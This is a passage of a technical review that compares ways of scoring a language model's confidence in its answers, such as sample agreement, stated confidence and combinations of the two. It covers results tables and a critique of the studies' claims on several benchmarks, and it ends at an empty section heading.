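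| Ethics | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 | 0.132 | 0.202 | 0.038 |
| Mean | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.069 |

Avg-Conf's six ECE values average 0.115. The paper prints 0.148, which may be a copying error because it matches Avg-Conf's mean on GPT-3.5.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that Pair-Rank is better for calibration and Avg-Conf for telling right answers from wrong ones. The table supports the claim about Pair-Rank on average, though Pair-Rank has the lowest ECE on only three of the six sets. The support for Avg-Conf is weaker. Avg-Conf has the best AUROC on five sets, but it falls to 0.410 on GSM8K, which is worse than chance, and its mean AUROC is no better than that of plain agreement.

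The swings on GSM8K and ethics are strange for a rule that mostly breaks ties. Each rule also selects the final answer, so two columns in the same row may hold scores for different answers, which could explain the swings. A misprint is also possible. On the other four sets, Avg-Conf beats agreement by a more believable 0.038 on average.

A second comparison uses GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompts and covers five sets.

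| Questions | AUROC: one stated percentage | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: Avg-Conf | ECE: agreement | ECE: Avg-Conf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.688 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.662 | 0.233 | 0.159 |
| Law | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| Ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.207 | 0.158 |
| Mean | 0.564 | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.148 |

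Here Avg-Conf is almost the same as agreement on GSM8K, which makes the 0.410 for GPT-4 look even odder. The mean AUROC rises by only 0.015, mostly from StrategyQA. ECE improves on four of the five datasets. Xiong and colleagues attribute the advantage to finer scores, since the stated percentages fill the gaps between the few values that agreement can take.

They also collected samples by putting a false hint in the prompt, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", on the theory that a confident model would stick to its answer. On these samples, agreement had a mean AUROC of 0.696 and Avg-Conf had 0.702, both lower than with ordinary repeated sampling.

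Overall, no method in the study consistently beat the others, and all of them struggled with questions that need professional knowledge. On law, neither model reached an AUROC of 0.7 with any of these rules. Xiong and colleagues still recommend the ranked-guess prompt with ordinary sampling, followed by Pair-Rank if the confidence value itself matters (to calculate an expected risk, for instance) or Avg-Conf if the aim is to catch errors, though the evidence for the Avg-Conf recommendation is thin.

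### The model's own samples as answer options

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models judged an answer more accurately when they were also shown their other samples. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to produce the confidence score.

The method first samples several answers from the language model. A natural language inference model, the same type of classifier that BSDetector uses to find contradictions, then groups answers with compatible meanings. The first answer in each group represents that group as an option in a multiple-choice question. The same language model receives this question, and the probability it gives to each option is the confidence in that answer.

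For the digit of √2, the samples 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6 would become a question with two options, 5 and 6. If the model gave 5 a probability of 0.8, that would be the confidence in 5, compared with an agreement of 0.6. The number of samples that gave each answer doesn't directly affect the score. Sampling mainly finds the rival answers, and the probabilities the model assigns decide between them. That may be why Cao and colleagues got competitive results with as few as two additional samples. They also report that the method consistently outperformed the baselines across several models and datasets.

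The method needs the probabilities of the option tokens, so it can't be used with closed models that return only text. And if every sample contains the same wrong answer, there is no other answer to compare it with.

### Evidence from several confidence prompts

SteerConf (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five prompts instead of repeating one. The prompts steer the model towards attitudes ranging from cautious to highly confident, and a fixed rule merges the five answers and their stated percentages. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) keeps the five prompts but fits the merging rule to labelled answers. Both methods need only the model's text, not its token probabilities.

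DirEAG is short for Dirichlet Evidence Aggregation. It first corrects each stated percentage q, because 90% may mean something different after a cautious prompt than after a confident one:

q′ = σ(b + s · logit(q))

The logit function turns a probability into a log-odds value, and σ turns it back. Each of the five prompts has its own shift b, and all five share the slope s. Because s is positive, a higher percentage from the same prompt stays higher.

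The corrected values then accumulate as evidence for the answers:

evidence for answer a = prior + Σ w · q′, over the samples that answer a

Here w is a learned weight for the prompt. Up to this point, the method resembles Avg-Conf with corrected percentages. The important addition is an extra state, "none of these answers is right", which collects the doubt:

evidence for "none" = prior + β₀ + γ · Σ w · (1 − q′), over all samples

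Dividing each total by the sum of all the totals gives probabilities. β₀ and γ are learned constants. A small prior, the same for every state, keeps any total from being zero.

In the earlier example, A has confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and B has 0.95 twice. To keep the sums simple, suppose the percentages need no correction, w = 1, γ = 1, β₀ = 0.2 and the total prior is 0.3, or 0.1 for each of the three states. The evidence is then 2.7 for A, 2.0 for B and 0.8 for "none", so A gets 2.7 / 5.5 = 0.49. If instead all five samples gave the same answer at 20% confidence, Avg-Conf would be 1. DirEAG would split the prior between two states, giving that answer 1.15 / 5.5 = 0.21 and "none" the other 0.79. It can therefore detect a repeated error if the model states low confidence in it.

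Finally, a second correction, fitted to labelled answers, turns the winning answer's share of the vote into a probability of being right. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.428 to 0.028.

Xu and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of maths problems, including GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. DirEAG had a lower ECE than SteerConf in all nine combinations of model and problem set, as expected, since only DirEAG has corrections fitted to labelled answers. SteerConf had the higher AUROC in eight of the nine, but it got fewer questions right in all of them, by 1.6 to 12 percentage points. Some of its additional errors may have been easy to spot, which would raise its AUROC.

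The more useful comparison is with a version of DirEAG that uses the same five answers and final correction but ignores the stated percentages. The difference shows how much the percentages add.

| Model | Questions | AUROC: votes only | AUROC: votes and percentages | Accuracy: votes only | Accuracy: votes and percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.857 | 0.862 | 88.6% | 89.1% |
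| | SVAMP | 0.816 | 0.813 | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| | GSM-Hard | 0.830 | 0.844 | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.856 | 0.852 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| | SVAMP | 0.832 | 0.831 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| | GSM-Hard | 0.837 | 0.851 | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 0.821 | 0.834 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| | SVAMP | 0.723 | 0.729 | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| | GSM-Hard | 0.784 | 0.827 | 50.3% | 50.4% |

The percentages raise the AUROC in six cases and lower it slightly in three, for an average gain of 0.010. The gains are most consistent on GSM-Hard, where the models make the most mistakes. ECE is better in five cases and worse in four, so the full method's good calibration comes more from the final correction than from the stated confidence. The tests used small models on problems with a single numerical answer. Xu and colleagues avoided the newest frontier models because those might make too few errors on standard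 arithmetic to analyse.

### Does weighting pick better answers?

Scores for the candidate answers can also be used to choose which one the user sees. Chen and Mueller did this with BSDetector. They sampled five candidates from GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored each and returned the highest-scoring one. On the question about the tower of blocks, the candidates 24, 16 and 20 scored 0.137, 0.406 and 0.929, so the method returned 20, the correct answer.

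With a plain prompt, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 70%, but this was probably due more to the chain-of-thought samples than to confidence, since a single chain-of-thought answer is right 71% of the time. With chain of thought throughout, the gain was only 2 points. On SVAMP, the gains were 7 points with the plain prompt and 5 with chain of thought, and on CSQA and TriviaQA they were between 1 and 4.

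The baseline was a single answer at temperature 0. Chen and Mueller don't report a majority vote, which a user with several samples would try first. A vote over five samples takes 5 runs, while scoring five candidates takes 20 (five to generate the candidates, five for comparison samples and two self-assessments per candidate). Without a majority-vote baseline, the test can't show whether using the self-assessments gave better answers than voting alone.

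In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers counted double, it would need fewer than 10.

Their method lets the model finish its reasoning and answer, then adds a short request to rate its confidence. If the system can reuse its earlier computation, the request costs about 20 tokens of input and one of output. A softmax then turns the ratings c of all the samples into voting weights:

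weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(cⱼ / τ)

The constant τ sets how much the ratings affect the vote. A very large τ gives every sample the same weight, as in a plain majority vote, while a τ near 0 gives all the weight to the most confident sample. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned τ for each model on 10% of the questions, so this version needs some labelled answers.

The experiments covered nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a harder maths set, a broad knowledge test and a set of reasoning puzzles. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over a majority vote with the same number of samples. The gains are relative, so a gain of 1% lifts an accuracy of 60% to 60.6%.

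| Confidence rating | Needs token probabilities? | Gain with 5 samples | Gain with 10 samples | Votes needed to match 10 weighted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | no | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Written number from 0 to 100 | no | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Average probability of the response's tokens | yes | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | yes | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

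Weighting votes by stated confidence picks better answers, but the improvement is small, particularly when only text is available. The savings in samples look much bigger than the gains in accuracy because a majority vote's accuracy barely rises after the first few samples, so it can need many more samples to make up a difference of half a percentage point.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested the stated confidences as raw voting weights, without the softmax. The gain was 0.7% with 5 samples, 0.4% with 10 and 0.1% with 30. Avg-Conf picks the same winner, since it divides every answer's total by the same sum, so using it to choose answers would probably give similar gains.

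Giving the ratings too much weight makes the results worse. With written numbers from 0 to 100 and an untuned τ of 1, the weighted vote was 1.4% worse than a majority vote at 10 samples and 2.6% worse at 30. A sample rated 95 then has e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of one rated 90, so the agreement between samples hardly counts. Using the token-probability rating to pick the single most confident answer was also 4.5% worse than voting at 10 samples. Using that rating only to break ties gained 1.3% at 5 samples, compared with 1.6% for the full method.

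The written 0 or 1 was the best-calibrated rating after rescaling, with an ECE of 0.005, but gave the smallest gain when used to choose answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states those figures as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't help to choose between them.

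They therefore measure how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong answer *to the same question*. The figure was 52.2% for the written 0 or 1, 56.1% for the written number, 59.0% for the average token probability and 62.3% for the probability of the token "1". The gains follow the same order, and even the best figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance. These low figures may also explain why Avg-Conf adds so little to agreement as a confidence score. Avg-Conf divides by the total confidence for the question, which removes the information about which questions are hard and leaves only the comparison between answers to the same question, where these ratings are weakest.

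The DirEAG experiments also suggest that stated confidence has little effect on which answer is chosen. Adding the percentages to the votes never lowered accuracy, but raised it by at most one point. The choice of prompt mattered more. A plain majority vote over five ordinary chain-of-thought samples was more accurate than DirEAG in all six tests on Qwen and Gemma, by up to 11 points, while DirEAG was more accurate in all three tests on Mistral, by up to 15 points. For some models, Xu and colleagues' steering prompts may therefore lower accuracy by more than counting the stated confidence can raise it.

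## How much does combining gain over either signal alone?

Averaging agreement and stated confidence raises AUROC by about 0.04 over the better of the two signals, given the same samples and the same answers to score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, from three reasoning models and 17 tasks. The paper's headline gain is much larger, 0.129 in mathematics, but it compares two samples with one.

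### Calls, prompts and the answer being scored

A comparison between a combined score and a single signal is fair only if both use the same number of model calls, the same prompts and the same answer.

Both signals improve with more samples, so a combined score over five samples should be compared with agreement alone and the average stated percentage alone over the same five. BSDetector makes eight calls per question, so a fair baseline would be agreement over eight samples.

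Most of BSDetector's gain on GSM8K came from its chain-of-thought prompt, which the sampling baseline lacked. A prompt that changes the samples also changes how much they agree.

On the same samples, agreement can have a higher AUROC for single answers than for majority answers, because some errors are easier to detect than others. Suppose a model gives the right answer in seven of ten samples and a different wrong answer in each of the other three. A sample picked at random is wrong 30% of the time, but each wrong answer has an agreement of only 0.1, so it is easy to detect. The majority answer is right, so scoring only that answer leaves out these easy errors.

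### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues used three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at the high reasoning setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The 13,609 questions fall into three domains. Mathematics combines GSM8K, 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a US mathematics competition) and the maths part of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions. STEM combines seven more MMLU-Pro subjects with GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Humanities covers the other six MMLU-Pro subjects, including law, business and a category called "other".

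Each prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, an answer, and a number from 1 to 100 for the model's confidence in it. The combined score of the majority answer is a weighted average like BSDetector's,

C = βA + (1 − β)V

where A is the agreement and V, in place of a self-assessment, is the mean stated percentage of the samples that gave that answer. The default β is 0.5. If two samples both answer 5, one at 90% and the other at 80%, then A = 1, V = 0.85 and C = 0.925. If one answers 5 at 90% and the other 6 at 80%, a random draw settles the tie. When the draw picks 5, A = 0.5, V = 0.9 and C = 0.7.

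The researchers collected ten samples per question from each model. To estimate the AUROC at a sample budget of K, they drew K of the ten at random for every question, computed the scores, and repeated this many times. They averaged over models and over the tasks in each domain, so the 60 AIME problems count as much as the 1,351 MMLU-Pro maths questions. They left out ECE and the Brier score because neither signal is on a reliable probability scale.

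At any fixed K, this design meets all three conditions for a fair comparison. The three scores come from the same samples and the same prompt, and they all rate the majority answer. The table gives the AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

| Domain | Score | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | n/a | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
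| | Combined | n/a | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM (8 tasks) | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | n/a | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | n/a | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities (6 tasks) | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | n/a | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | n/a | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

With one sample, agreement is always 1, so it can't rank anything. With two or more samples, the combined score outperforms both signals in every domain.

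Stated confidence also beats agreement in every domain, and Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake it at any budget up to eight samples. That is true of the domain averages but not of every task. At K = 8, agreement is ahead by 8.3 points on AIME, 7.4 on law, 0.8 on physics and 0.5 on engineering.

### Where the 12.9 points come from

In mathematics, the AUROC rises from 0.713 for one stated percentage to 0.842 for the combined score over two samples, a reported gain of 12.9 points. Of that gain, 2.1 points come from using a second sample with stated confidence alone, and the other 10.8 come from combining the two signals.

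Even 10.8 points overestimates the gain, because the better single signal differs from task to task. In mathematics, agreement is much better on AIME and stated confidence is better on the other two sets. Each signal's average over the three tasks includes those where it is weak, while the combined score benefits from each signal where it is strong. A stricter test compares the combined score with the better signal on each task and then averages the gains. The next table gives the gains computed both ways, in points of AUROC.

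| Domain | Two samples combined, against one stated percentage | Over the domain's better signal, K = 2 | Same, K = 5 | Same, K = 8 | Over each task's better signal, K = 2 | Same, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.9 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| STEM | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Humanities | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

By the strict measure, combining the signals gains 3 to 6 points in every domain, and mathematics is only slightly ahead of the others. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals combine most effectively in mathematics, the subject on which developers train reasoning models hardest. Much of the support for that conclusion comes from the AIME problems, where two samples combined beat one stated percentage by 23.1 points, compared with 6.8 on the MMLU-Pro maths questions and 9.0 on GSM8K. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics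 would be 7.9 points.

The AIME figures are also very noisy. The model gpt-oss-20b solves 96% to 98% of the 60 problems, so its AUROC depends on where one to three wrong answers fall in the ranking. With a single wrong answer, the AUROC is the share of the 59 right answers that score higher than it. Across the random draws, the standard deviation of this model's AIME result was 14 to 23 points for either signal alone.

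The strict measure understates the benefit of combining a little, because it picks the better signal on each task in hindsight, which a user without labelled answers can't do. On law questions at K = 8, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.594, agreement 0.668, and the combined score 0.681. On computer science, stated confidence is the stronger signal at 0.760, agreement has 0.688, and the combined score 0.787. Using the weaker signal instead of the combined score would have lowered AUROC by about 0.09 on law and 0.10 on computer science. In practice, avoiding that loss may matter more than the gain over the better signal.

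At K = 2, the combined score beats the better of the two signals alone in all 51 pairs of model and task (three models, 17 tasks). At K = 8, it does better in 48 pairs, ties in one and does worse in two, both on GPQA and both by less than a point.

The size of the gain from combining is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The random draws change which samples represent each question but always use the same questions, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 60 AIME problems or 198 GPQA questions. The intervals also shrink as K approaches the pool size of ten because the draws overlap more. For example, any two draws of eight samples share at least six.

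The wording of the confidence request may have inflated the gain in mathematics too. Del and colleagues compared three ways to ask for a percentage along with the answer. Their main experiments used a prompt that tells the model to treat its answer as fixed and rate how certain it feels. In mathematics, that prompt had an AUROC of 0.694, against 0.732 for simply asking how likely the answer was to be correct. It was 1 point behind the simple request in STEM and 1.4 points ahead in humanities. Combining would probably have added less in mathematics if the main experiments had used the simple request.

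They also tried self-assessment, in which a second run reads the whole reasoning trace and rates the answer. The best version reached 0.738 in mathematics, less than 0.01 above the simple request, and used about twice the compute. Drawing another sample and combining the signals is a better use of a second run.

### Two samples against eight

Combining sample agreement with stated confidence over two samples gives a higher average AUROC than either signal alone over eight samples, in all three domains. Each sample from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens, so drawing fewer samples lowers the cost. Del and colleagues recommend drawing two samples and combining the signals.

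The two-sample combination beats the best single signal at K = 8 on 14 of the 17 tasks and does worse on the other three. Its lead is only 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on the MMLU-Pro maths questions.

| Task | Combined, K = 2 | Stated confidence, K = 8 | Agreement, K = 8 | Combined, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.821 |
| Law | 0.654 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| AIME | 0.895 | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.941 |

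The losses are small, between 0.5 and 1.4 points. If the better single signal is again chosen separately for each task, combining both signals with two samples beats using that signal alone with eight by an average of 0.1 points in mathematics, 1.7 in STEM and 1.1 in humanities. So in mathematics, combining the signals does about as well with a quarter of the samples, which is a large reduction but a different claim from the reported lead of 2.8 points.

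This comparison breaks two of the three conditions. It deliberately uses unequal numbers of calls, but the answers also differ. A majority vote over eight samples is right more often than one over two, with accuracies of 91.9% against 89.6% in mathematics, 81.0% against 79.1% in STEM and 67.7% against 65.9% in humanities. The extra six samples fix some errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect. A user who draws only two samples loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

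Beyond two samples, the combined score improves slowly. Going from two to eight adds 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 in the other domains. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, the combined score falls slightly, from 0.822 to 0.813, while stated confidence alone rises from 0.796 to 0.820. Differences this small are within the noise, but they suggest that on some tasks, agreement adds almost nothing once a model's stated percentage is averaged over many samples.

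### Why the weight hardly matters

BSDetector gives agreement a weight of 0.7, with no comparison to other weights. Del and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 1 at K = 2, 5 and 8. The average AUROC stayed nearly the same over a wide range and dropped only near 0 and 1, where one signal has almost no weight. They conclude that equal weights are good enough and that the gain depends on having both signals.

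Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this at K = 2, although Del and colleagues don't offer or test this explanation. With two samples, agreement is either 1 or 0.5. An answer on which both samples agree scores β + (1 − β)V₁, and an answer on which they disagree scores β/2 + (1 − β)V₂. The second answer ranks higher only if

V₂ − V₁ > β / (2(1 − β))

At β = 0.5, an answer with lower agreement needs a stated confidence more than 50 percentage points higher to outrank one with higher agreement. Gaps that large are rare when most stated confidences are high. At β = 0.3, a lead of 21 points is enough. From β = 2/3 upward, the lead would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so every weight from there up to just below 1 produces the same ranking. Over most of the range, the combined score sorts answers by agreement first and uses stated confidence to order those with equal agreement.

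For example, at equal weights, an answer with full agreement and a stated confidence of 60% scores 0.8, while an answer with 50% agreement and a stated confidence of 95% scores 0.725. The second answer ranks higher only when β, the weight on agreement, is below about 0.41.

This also shows why the second signal helps so much at K = 2. When a score has only two values, its AUROC is

0.5 + (share of right answers with the high value − share of wrong answers with the high value) / 2

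An AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics means that the two samples agreed 41 percentage points more often when the majority answer was right than when it was wrong. Agreement is therefore useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, but all answers with full agreement tie, including repeated errors. Stated confidence breaks those ties. At β = 1 the ties return, and the AUROC drops.

The argument is weaker at larger budgets. With eight samples, agreement moves in steps of 0.125, and at equal weights a lead of 12.5 percentage points in stated confidence cancels one step. Changing the weight then reorders many more answers, so the flat curves at K = 5 and K = 8 are better evidence that the choice is unimportant. But the curves are averages over whole domains, and a higher weight on agreement might still do better on law questions, where agreement is much the stronger signal. The weight also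 changes the value of every score, which matters if someone reads the score as a probability.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In Del and colleagues' results, adding stated confidence to agreement gains 11.6 to 13.6 points at K = 2 and 5.7 to 9.0 points at K = 8. The gains described in earlier sections are much smaller, with an average of 1.0 point when DirEAG counts percentages in its votes and 2.3 points when a weighted average adds self-assessment to claim-level agreement. Those experiments used small chat models, and the claim-level one measured agreement over 20 samples, which leaves less for a second signal to add. The method of combining the signals may also matter, since DirEAG puts the percentages inside the vote.

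Other recent studies help less than their titles promise, because they combine different signals or compare unequal budgets.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, come closest to a test of the same idea. Their method, DINCO, starts from the observation that a model may accept several incompatible answers when it knows little about a subject. If it doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born, it might give 60% to 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. The method works as follows:

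1. The model answers the question and then produces alternative answers, called distractors. Where token probabilities are available, a search for the most probable alternatives supplies them. Otherwise, a prompt asks for a list.
2. The model rates its confidence in each answer separately.
3. A natural language inference model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.
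4. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
5. The result is averaged with agreement, at equal weights.

The confidences for the two birth years add up to 1.2, so dividing by that total lowers the confidence in 1980 from 0.6 to 0.5. If 1980 were the answer in four out of ten samples, the final score would be (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45.

Compared with the best baseline, DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models) and 0.055 on claims in biographies. With 10 calls to the model, it also did better than sample agreement with 100, which suggests that more sampling can't replace a second signal. But these gains come from both the correction for distractors and the averaging, so they don't measure what averaging alone contributes. They are also measured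 in ECE, so they can't be compared directly with Del and colleagues' AUROC results.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of score on Llama 3.2 3B in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. Their hybrid, CoCoA, uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. It multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples, so a high product means high uncertainty. They also tested votes weighted by stated percentages, using the same formula as Avg-Conf. The table gives the AUROC for each, computed using separately drawn samples.

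| Questions | One stated percentage | Votes weighted by percentage (5 samples) | Agreement (5 samples) | Token probabilities | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | 0.636 | n/a | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | n/a | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that the hybrid, CoCoA, is the most reliable method overall and improves both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. The calibration claim holds on three of the four datasets, but the separation claim doesn't hold up. CoCoA's AUROC is at most 1.4 points higher than that of token probabilities alone, the same on TriviaQA and 5.2 points lower on GSM8K, so it is slightly lower on average. Multiplying the two signals also has a weakness that averaging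 them avoids. When the model repeats an error across samples, the dissimilarity is close to zero, so the product is too, however low a probability the model gives the answer.

On TriviaQA, the weighted votes are 10 points behind agreement. This comparison may be unfair to them, because the agreement score uses the similarity in meaning between answers, while a vote requires deciding which answers are the same. The columns also use different answers. The model was right about 50% of the time with the prompts for stated confidence and 61% with the prompt for token probabilities.

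Unequal budgets can change which signal does better. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine small reasoning models on maths and factual questions, in 36 combinations. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.635 for stated confidence, even with the best of ten confidence prompts. Stated confidence did better in Del and colleagues' results. But Zollo and colleagues measured agreement over 100 samples and stated confidence with one extra response. They also scored a single sampled answer instead of the majority answer that Del and colleagues scored, and this probably made errors easier for agreement to catch. Zollo and colleagues didn't test a combination, so their results don't show whether adding stated confidence to agreement over 100 samples would have helped.

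*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and found no gain in ranking from combining signals. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and a combination that averages the signals' ranks had 0.30. The 95% intervals run from about 0.03 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with a gain of several points or with a loss. The combination had a much lower ECE, 0.13 against 0.30, but part of that may be luck. Ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and GPT-4.1 mini gets roughly half of GPQA right. On an easier set, the same scores would be far too low.

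None of these comparisons includes a 2026 frontier model, and a search of recent preprints found no test of agreement combined with stated confidence on one. Ding also examined Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only for agreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of its scores uses agreement. The gain of about four points therefore comes from tests on open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

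## When do the two signals carry different information?

Averaging agreement with stated confidence raises AUROC by about four points because each signal detects some errors that the other misses. Chen and Mueller expected this when they designed BSDetector. But both signals come from the same model, so both miss some errors.

### Four questions

Self-assessment can add information to sample agreement when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but the tempting answer is 10p. If a model answers 10p in all five samples, agreement is 1. To assess that answer, the model only has to check it. If the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. A model that does this sum will mark the answer incorrect.

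Suppose you ask a model which planet is the hottest, and it answers Mercury every time because Mercury is closest to the Sun. The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. The model has no calculation to check, and its self-assessment relies on the same wrong association that produced the answer. It therefore marks Mercury correct, and neither signal reveals the error.

Consistent answers usually deserve more confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* and found that it commonly held across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. But some errors are systematic. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models repeat the same false answers in different settings, and with high certainty.

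In *HACK*, a follow-up study, the same group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked at false answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. They first checked that the model consistently gave the right answer when asked directly, then put the same question in other prompts and collected the errors. With three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending partly on the threshold for "high". The high-certainty errors persisted across prompts more than the others did, so rewording the question is a poor way to expose them.

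*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), whose tests include newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. A DeepSeek model at its low setting had almost the same average confidence in its right and wrong answers.

The two signals can differ when a model's sampled answers vary. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model which sequence of energy transformations occurs after someone turns on a battery-operated flashlight. Five of ten samples gave the correct answer, "chemical, electrical, light", and the other five answered "electrical, chemical, light". The paper prints one explanation for each answer. Both are equally assured, and each opens by declaring its own option correct. If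 the model states 95% confidence in the wrong option, that figure is misleading, but the agreement of 0.5 is a useful warning.

With the chat models that Nan and colleagues tested, agreement was the better signal. On GSM8K, agreement over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.891 for Llama 3 8B and 0.824 for GPT-4o, while a single self-assessment had 0.636 and 0.663. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's gap was smaller, 0.693 against 0.641. The comparison is uneven because agreement used ten samples and self-assessment used one extra prompt. The two models also have identical self-assessment results on a harder maths set, which looks like a copying error. The gap on GSM8K is large enough that agreement still looks better there despite both problems.

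Sampled answers can also disagree because the question has more than one correct answer. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model answered Robert Borden in some samples and Arthur Meighen in others. Meighen succeeded Borden in July of that year, so both answers are defensible. Agreement is low, but the model can rightly state high confidence in either name. Stated confidence helps in this case, unless the answer key accepts only one name.

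The table lists the four questions with invented confidence values. The combined score weights both signals equally, and the scored answer to the flashlight question is wrong.

| Question | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combined score | Outcome | Signal that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the ball | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | wrong | self-assessment |
| Hottest planet | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | wrong | neither |
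| Flashlight | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | wrong | agreement |
| Prime minister in 1920 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | right | stated confidence |

The flashlight and prime minister examples have the same pair of values, so no formula that uses only these two numbers can separate them, but the text of the answers can. Nan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-mini read the ten answers to each question and decide whether they differed because the question was ambiguous, because the model lacked some knowledge, or both. They then clarified each question, sampled ten new answers, and measured how much the spread of answers had shrunk.

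On AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions, clarification reduced the spread of Llama 3 8B's answers by 37% where o1-mini had attributed the spread to ambiguity and by 24% where it had attributed it to missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reductions were 42% and 30%. On elementary science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's reductions were nearly equal, at 28% and 24%. o1-mini's diagnoses are therefore somewhat informative but far from reliable. Even on the AmbigQA questions that it classified as ambiguous, more than half of the spread remained after clarification.

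### The effect of correlation

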